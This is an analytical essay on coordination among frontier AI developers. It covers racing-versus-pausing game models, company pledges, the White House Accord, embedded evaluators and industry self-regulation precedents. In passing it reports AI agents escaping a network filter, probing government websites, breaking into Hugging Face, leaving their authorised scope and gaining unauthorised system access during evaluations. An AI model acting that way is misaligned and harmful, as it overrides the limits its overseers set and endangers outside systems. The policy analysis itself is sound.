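The lower cut-off is the same as in the comparison of outcomes. Any company can secure at least the payoff of a joint race by racing on its own, so it will not accept a plan that gives it less. The upper cut-off is the level of danger above which a company in the lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. It is higher because the company gives up its own growth at the full rate α while its rival does not slow down in return.

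In the middle range, both companies do better if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, but whose rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. That 1.5% loss is small, but it makes racing the better response to a racing rival. An agreement would be most useful in this range because it could move both companies from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one without changing any payoff.

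Below the lower cut-off, the two companies race because they prefer both racing to both holding back. The public may prefer that they hold back, since the model counts a disaster only as lost company profits. The companies have no joint interest in an agreement to do so, so a government would have to change their payoffs.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect is no larger than the first. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as companies get further above the threshold, since patient companies care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. Neither faster safety progress nor patience guarantees pacing.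 When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

An agreement to pace is also easier to sustain if the parties make it early. If capability is already far above the threshold, safety would take a long time to catch up, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine the threat to race forever after any departure. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both companies prefer pacing to racing. The threat is credible because racing is each company's best response once the other races. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider whether the companies would forgive each other and return to pacing, as both would want to in the middle range.

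Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a company keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time, and its rival learns of it only at deployment. A company can race in secret during that lag and keep the lead it has built, even if its rival races as soon as it finds out. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, the formula gives the longest lag that pacing can survive as about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units do not correspond to months or years, but the ratio shows that companies need to learn about each other's internal progress much sooner when the shared danger is smaller. At or above the upper cut-off, pacing can survive any lag.

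This is an argument for letting outsiders see internal models before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that each company host an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In this model a shorter detection lag never hurts, because each company knows that the other is rational. The trap in which faster detection undermines an agreement arises only when the companies doubt each other's rationality.

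### Is a moratorium in a state's own interest?

Two recent models of states racing towards very powerful AI lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can stop them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that self-interest can support a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work). In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds that rational states keep racing no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be.

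In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the technology, which ruins both states. A state that pauses and still wins is safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of K on the same scale.

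For two evenly matched states, with a winner that takes everything and fairly low technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

- If K is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If K is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If K is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Unequal states can also end up in a fourth situation, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader with a 95% chance of winning an even contest would pause however low the cost of catastrophe, since it is likely to win anyway. The laggard could raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and would do so unless K were above about 3.9.

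Between 1.6 and 8.9, self-interest permits a moratorium but does not ensure one, so the states are back in an assurance game. A state that "pauses" here can also still develop superintelligence first, and do so without risk. This is closer to very careful development than to a ban, and it makes pausing more attractive than it would be under a real moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and the creation of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh what it hopes to gain by winning.

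Tan's model begins with a race already under way. The first state to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss K. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)K − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)K

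The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, whatever the value of K.

For example, let I be 1, π be 80%, V be 4 and K be 20. The leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower 4.0, so each state would rather lead. Each prefers to lead for any prize above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If K rises to 100, the lower figure stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 26.25. Greater danger therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

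The models differ mainly in whether they allow the rival to hold back. Tan compares leading with following, and following means that the rival deploys. If neither deployed, both would avoid an expected loss. If that outcome is valued at 0, a state that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, because deploying is valued at −1.8. These are the preferences of an assurance game, in which K matters a great deal. Tan acknowledges the difference when comparing the model with an earlier one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which players choose whether to begin racing. Tan also expects reliable monitoring to restore caution when it shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy. But close to the finish, a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

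The models also differ on whether one state's caution reduces the danger. In the evenly matched example from Roussel and colleagues, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and 12.3% if only one does, because the careful state might still win. Without that drop of 2.7 percentage points, a state would not choose to pause while its rival raced, whatever the value of K. In Tan's basic model, the danger is the same whichever state deploys.

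Tan then lets each state believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's, which makes the fear of catastrophe a reason to hurry. In the example with K at 20, suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. It would deploy first for any prize above zero, mainly to keep its rival from doing so. An agreement on common safety tests could weaken this motive by giving each side evidence about the other's standards.

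The two models make different predictions about what follows a serious but survivable accident. Roussel and colleagues predict that such an accident would make a moratorium more likely by making catastrophe seem worse. Tan expects little effect unless the accident leads governments to change the payoffs. OpenAI's decision to pause training after a security incident in September 2026 fits the first prediction better, but one company's short pause to fix its own security is weak evidence of how two states would behave close to AGI.

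Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One way is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, which would have to be about 44% in the example where K is 20. Another is to require a deposit that developers forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice K to match the full harm to society, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. The case against pauses is strongest when states can't observe each other's restraint. If they can, a pause changes what each expects the other to do, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

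### Five questions to ask of an agreement

These models suggest five questions to ask about any pledge, standard, contract or treaty. The figures in the table come from the worked examples with the standard payoffs.

| Question | What has to be true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does joining pay? | The gain from mutual restraint exceeds the cost of monitoring, and a refuser can't enjoy the others' restraint for free | Monitoring may cost each party up to 1.5 |
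| Does keeping the terms pay? | Either cheating brings no gain, or the later loss outweighs it | A cheat gains 0.7 a month until discovery, then loses 1.5 a month |
| Do the others see defection in time? | They find out while they can still respond | Within 8 months, if a lead has a 10% monthly chance of becoming final |
| Is the answer credible? | The punisher prefers responding to tolerating the breach, and won't simply forgive it | Racing back yields 1.0 and tolerating the breach 0.6, but forgiving yields 2.5 |
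| Do the terms survive change? | The other four answers stay the same as the technology and the parties change | If T rises to 5.0, the 8 months become 3 |

With outside enforcement, a company's competitors don't have to start a dangerous race to punish it for breaking a law, because a regulator can fine it. The fourth question is then whether the regulator will act, and whether the fine is large enough to matter to a company that expects to win an enormous market. States, by contrast, must respond to violations themselves.

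The fifth question is especially hard for AI. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time to become decisive. An agreement that passes every test when the parties sign it can fail later, even if nobody has cheated.

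## Voluntary pledges by AI companies

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge mostly risks its reputation, although the US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against deceptive claims. The risk to its reputation can be enough to make a company keep its pledge. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, a company gains 0.7 by advancing while its rival holds back. It will keep a promise to hold back if it would lose at least that much in customers, staff and goodwill by breaking it, but nobody has measured how much an AI company loses when it breaks a safety promise.

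Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks reputation is a strong force that works partly through hiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. Hiring pressure also seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to copy. A rival might publish a risk report to win over a few good engineers, but it would need a much better reason to give up months of training.

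### What a pledge can depend on

An unconditional pledge commits a company to hold back deployment no matter what its rivals do. In an assurance game this can work well, because a rival that trusts the pledge does better by holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival takes advantage of the pledge by racing, and the company that made it would be better off racing too. Rivals can work this out, so they have reason to doubt the pledge from the start.

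In other pledges, a company promises to stop if its model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability before certain safeguards are ready. Such a promise is very easy to keep while the threshold is far away. Once the company reaches it, the promise is as hard to keep as an unconditional one, and the company can usually rewrite the threshold it set. If every company used the same threshold, the leader would stop first and the others would catch up, but none could overtake it without breaking its pledge. If companies set their own thresholds, the one with the loosest threshold ends up ahead.

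A company can also pledge to hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. This kind of pledge does well on the five questions from the previous section. The company does not have to hold back alone, so it gives up little by joining, and its threat to resume is believable. But it must be able to see what its rivals are doing, and one company must stop first unless they all stop on an agreed date.

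### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and set security and deployment safeguards for each level. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, until the safeguards were adequate. This danger-threshold pledge made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

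A similar promise soon spread to much of the industry. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

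By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published such policies by the end of 2025, and the others faced no penalty. The commitments led several companies to write down thresholds for the first time, which is more than most joint statements achieve. But every company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, so the signatories never had a common stopping point.

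In October 2024, Anthropic added a note to its safety policy saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment to stop in the extreme case, which made no exception for a company in a close race.

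One reading is that Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause because of competition. Such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models became more capable and its rivals stayed close behind. Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's agreement, so the promise was a statement of its policy at the time, and others could not rely on it to limit the company's behaviour.

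Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old promise was never credible. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones lose influence over it. A company that foresees this will probably break an unconditional promise to stop, and its rivals will expect it to. On this view, Anthropic replaced a promise it would not have kept with a smaller one it might keep.

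A lead is a poor condition for a promise to pause, though the second reading is right about conditional promises in general. Suppose two evenly matched companies both adopt Anthropic's rule. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, and each gets 1.0 from racing instead of the 2.5 each would get if both paused. If they had promised to match each other's restraint, they could stop. Anthropic's rule does reward a rival's restraint indirectly, because a rival that pauses gives Anthropic a lead. But the rival would have to fall well behind before Anthropic was supposed to pause, and Anthropic decides when that has happened. The rule therefore calls for restraint mainly when a company would lose little by it, and not in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

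Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. This is closer to a matching promise, but it is only an expectation, and it doesn't specify which developers would have to slow down or how anyone would verify that they had.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its opening clause makes each company responsible "for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies promise one another very little, and the accord goes on to list four layers of control that each should build for itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety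 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. The clause covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to internal models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But it sets no danger threshold and does not require companies to stop if they find something alarming.

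Under the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Under the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors. These reports give directors better information about their own company, but rivals learn nothing from them unless somebody publishes them.

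The accord's verbs also affect whether it can be enforced. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective and possible to verify, monitor, and enforce. The author, who led a team at CFIUS, argues that a government lawyer would strike out the accord's statement that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, since nobody can show that a company has violated a belief. The accord uses "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

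This criticism is slightly too harsh on the wording. In the closing sentence, which The Western Journal also quotes, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. So they did commit themselves to the four layers, but they left out what would make the commitment testable, such as deadlines, minimum standards and a consequence for failure. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, but the accord itself creates no legal requirement.

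The accord also does nothing to slow a company down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is easy to join and to keep because a company can carry out all four layers while training and releasing models as fast as it likes.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This matters little while the accord restrains nobody. But if a later version limited training, any well-funded developer that had not signed could take the business that the signatories gave up.

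### Do dates make the accord checkable?

On 3 December, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines. The White House's wording, as reported by CNA, is stronger for some milestones than for others.

| Milestone | Date | Wording | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Whether the company names them |
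| A process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" announce | Whether an announcement appears |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | Whether the company publishes any |
| A meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The dates are an improvement. In October, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on the four layers. From 1 January, a journalist or a senator can ask who its auditor is, and the company will be embarrassed if it doesn't answer. The deadlines are also close enough that current executives will have to answer for them.

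Anyone can check whether the promised measures exist, but that does not show whether they work. A company could meet every deadline with a small team, a friendly auditor, weak standards and a single committee meeting. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum unless they agree on a common one at their regular meetings. There is also no penalty for missing a deadline.

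Anthropic was already working with outside evaluators in October, so it appears to have met the auditor milestone before it was set, and the deadline changes little for the company. It will be more informative to see whether a company without such arrangements hires an auditor by the end of December, and what that auditor is allowed to publish.

None of the milestones concerns the speed of development. They could still help a later agreement on speed, because a company can't prove it has kept to a training limit without people and records that outsiders trust.

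### Pauses that nobody had agreed on

These pledges asked for little restraint, but companies held back several times in 2026 without any agreement. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

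OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for most of its most capable models. Press accounts differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so this was a danger-threshold pause, with OpenAI judging whether the safeguards were sufficient.

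At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Rivals could see this restraint more easily than a training pause, because customers notice when an expected product does not arrive.

All three decisions followed an incident or a failed test. A company whose agents break into other people's systems has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of a worse accident. In the payoff table's terms, advancing had temporarily become worth less than holding back, even if a rival kept racing. OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively, and it presumably did, but continuing might have hurt it more.

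Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. It had its own incidents to deal with, and Mascellino notes that it has reported four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI were probably reacting to similar problems, although Anthropic's pause could look like a response to OpenAI's August pause. Neither company said it was stopping because the other had, and no rival publicly offered to match OpenAI's September pause.

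Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run, from November to January, is better evidence of restraint for its own sake. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic meant to use the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that a thief would need to copy it.

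A six-week delay is significant by the industry's standards. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, a sacrifice separate from the delay.

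The delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and postponed only one stage of work on the next one. Part of the effort went into fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which it would have had to fix eventually. A company that expects spies to steal its best model also protects its lead by securing the model's weights before training it.

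Neither Rojas nor Mathur mentions a rival that postponed its training in return. Rivals had little opportunity, because Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, when the original start date had already arrived or passed. Had he offered in October to wait six weeks if others did the same, their responses would have shown whether anyone wanted to reciprocate. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He said the delay could be extended. He does not think voluntary measures are enough, since a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, and his essay mainly proposes legislation.

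### Letting outsiders watch

Amodei had proposed a way to verify such promises in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

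He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match it. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's pledge leading a rival to make the same pledge, though the pledge Altman matched was to give evaluators access, not to slow down.

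A company gives up less by letting evaluators in than by stopping work, which may explain why this pledge spread more easily. The pledge could also make later promises to slow down more believable. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, because they would check whether a company follows its stated practices and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

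Anthropic carried out the first part of its pledge within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

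Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions, for example of customer data and some details of model architecture. This right to publish matters more to rivals than the access, since a company could otherwise keep unwelcome findings secret.

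Six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some interest in more testing, but his point about workload is plausible, especially for subtle problems. A team of six could easily overlook a flawed safety evaluation, but it would have a good chance of noticing if hundreds of colleagues started a training run the company had promised to postpone.

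Because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, it could still withdraw it, but the withdrawal would be hard to hide. If evaluators at several companies had the right to report losing access, a company planning to race in secret would first have to deceive or expel them, and expelling them would warn its rivals before the new model was finished.

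## Industry standards

Industry standards include compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together, as a common plug or file format does, and safety standards, which require tests, safeguards or limits. Companies usually follow compatibility standards voluntarily, but that doesn't mean they will do the same with safety standards, which often delay a product or make it more expensive.

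Suppose an AI product is worth 1.0 to its maker on its own. Following a compatibility standard costs 0.4 in engineering work but adds 1.9 if the rival follows it too, because customers can then combine the two products. If both follow it, each gets 1.0 − 0.4 + 1.9 = 2.5. The table compares this with a safety standard with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections. Following the safety standard means holding back a product until it passes its tests.

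| One company's payoff | The rival follows the standard | The rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the compatibility standard | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Ignore the compatibility standard | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follow the safety standard | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Ignore the safety standard | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The compatibility and safety standards differ only in what a company gets by ignoring the standard while its rival follows it. A company that ignores the compatibility standard loses 1.5 even if no inspector catches it, because its product doesn't work with anyone else's. Following that standard also takes little trust. By the formula for the assurance game, it is worthwhile if there is at least a 21% chance that the rival will follow it too. But a company that ignores the safety standard gains 0.7, and its customers may never find out.

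AI companies have been quick to join compatibility efforts. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards that let AI agents work with one another and with other software, reported 305 members less than a year after its launch in December 2025. They include the Chinese company Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada. This shows that competitors in different countries can agree on technical rules, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept rules that delay their products.

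### Who could make it expensive to ignore a safety standard

As with a voluntary pledge, a company will follow the safety standard if it would lose more than that 0.7 by ignoring it. The loss has to be larger if the violation might go undetected. If auditors catch only one violation in four, a company they catch has to lose more than 2.8.

Customers could impose some of this loss. If the whole payoff of 3.2 came from sales, customers who account for about 22% of those sales would have to refuse a product that did not meet the standard. Banks and government departments can do this through their contracts, and Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. But customers mainly protect themselves. A bank cares whether the model it buys leaks its data, but it cares much less whether the developer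 is training a dangerous model that the developer will never sell.

Insurers can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But they need records of past losses to set a fair price, and few yet exist for AI. The worst accidents could also cost more than any insurer could pay. Cloud providers have more influence, since they can refuse to supply computing power for training as well as for release. But they may be reluctant to do so, because Google develops AI in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent theirs.

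A government can make a standard compulsory. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans to do this for frontier AI companies that operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls during development, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The government has not published draft legislation, a starting date or the thresholds that would decide which companies the rules cover.

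Companies also share a reputation, so an accident at one can hurt them all. Suppose an accident at any of five companies makes each of them lose 1.0, and cutting corners raises the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. A company that cuts corners gains 0.7 and expects to lose only 0.2, so it goes ahead. The other four expect to lose 0.8 between them, which gives them good reason to police the careless company, but they still need a way to do it.

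### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

The chemical industry tried to protect its shared reputation after 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the American trade association for chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on areas including pollution, process safety and transport. They graded their own progress, and the association expelled no members for falling short in the programme's first decade.

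Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful the chemicals were, with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

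Members and non-members may have differed in other ways that affected these results. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), after trying to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

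The same two researchers also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Even if a code has no sanctions, it may help companies do what is already in their interest. An AI standard without sanctions could therefore spread good methods for keeping agents from escaping a test environment, but it probably couldn't get a company to give up a lead.

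American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every US nuclear operator belongs. About every two years, a team that includes experts from other operators inspects each plant for around two weeks. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's other chief executives at a private meeting, but not with the public.

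Operators also have a direct financial interest in how they and their competitors run their plants. The mutual insurer they own takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. If an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance, federal law makes all operators contribute, and each operator's share can exceed $150 million per reactor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

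Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run their reactors, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. We can't attribute the whole decline to INPO, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and no American plants were outside the system for comparison. Peer inspection also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

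Stockbrokers have less choice about obeying their industry's rules. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by members' fees. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers, and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

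FINRA can still fail to act on what it learns. In 2009, a committee of its own board found that FINRA had missed several chances to uncover the multibillion-dollar fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. It is also hard to know how brokers would behave without FINRA, since nearly all of them must belong to it.

INPO and FINRA both have inspectors who can see inside a company, and a company can't escape them without serious consequences. A broker expelled from FINRA loses its business, and a nuclear operator that fell out with INPO would face trouble with its insurer and its regulator. In both industries, a government agency can step in when the private body fails. Responsible Care had none of these features in the years King and Lenox studied, except for the government backstop of ordinary environmental law.

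INPO and FINRA also had an easier task than a body trying to slow AI development, because their standards did not require the best companies to stop improving their products while competitors caught up. A well-run reactor has fewer shutdowns and sells more electricity, and an honest broker can stay in business indefinitely.

### A standards authority for frontier AI

The most ambitious plan for AI self-regulation is modeled on FINRA. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model's release.

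Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding working-group meetings that month, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Their talks became public on 13 September, and OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a federal framework, but he said the leading companies had to create the body even without government support.

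The government's role soon ended. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before it got involved, according to *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (Asianet Newsable). That condition lets any large developer delay the plan by opposing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

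The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still being planned at the time of the last well-sourced report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* of 24 September. The article cited people familiar with the matter who expected a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An October news aggregator described the body as already formed, but it may have confused the working group with the organisation that group is preparing. It is safest to treat the authority as planned until the companies publish a charter or name its leaders.

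Most of what is known about its design comes from accounts of The Information's report. These accounts leave out much of what gives FINRA its power.

| | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade for the public | Voluntary; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders |
| Scope | Brokers' dealings with customers and markets | Testing before release, incident reports and qualifications for auditors |
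| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | None announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned at launch |

The companies also want the authority to define how their voluntary safety commitments should work. This could fill a gap in the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own audit method. If every company used the same definition of an adequate audit, outsiders could compare the results. But a common test delays a dangerous model only if failing it has consequences, and so far nobody has said what those would be.

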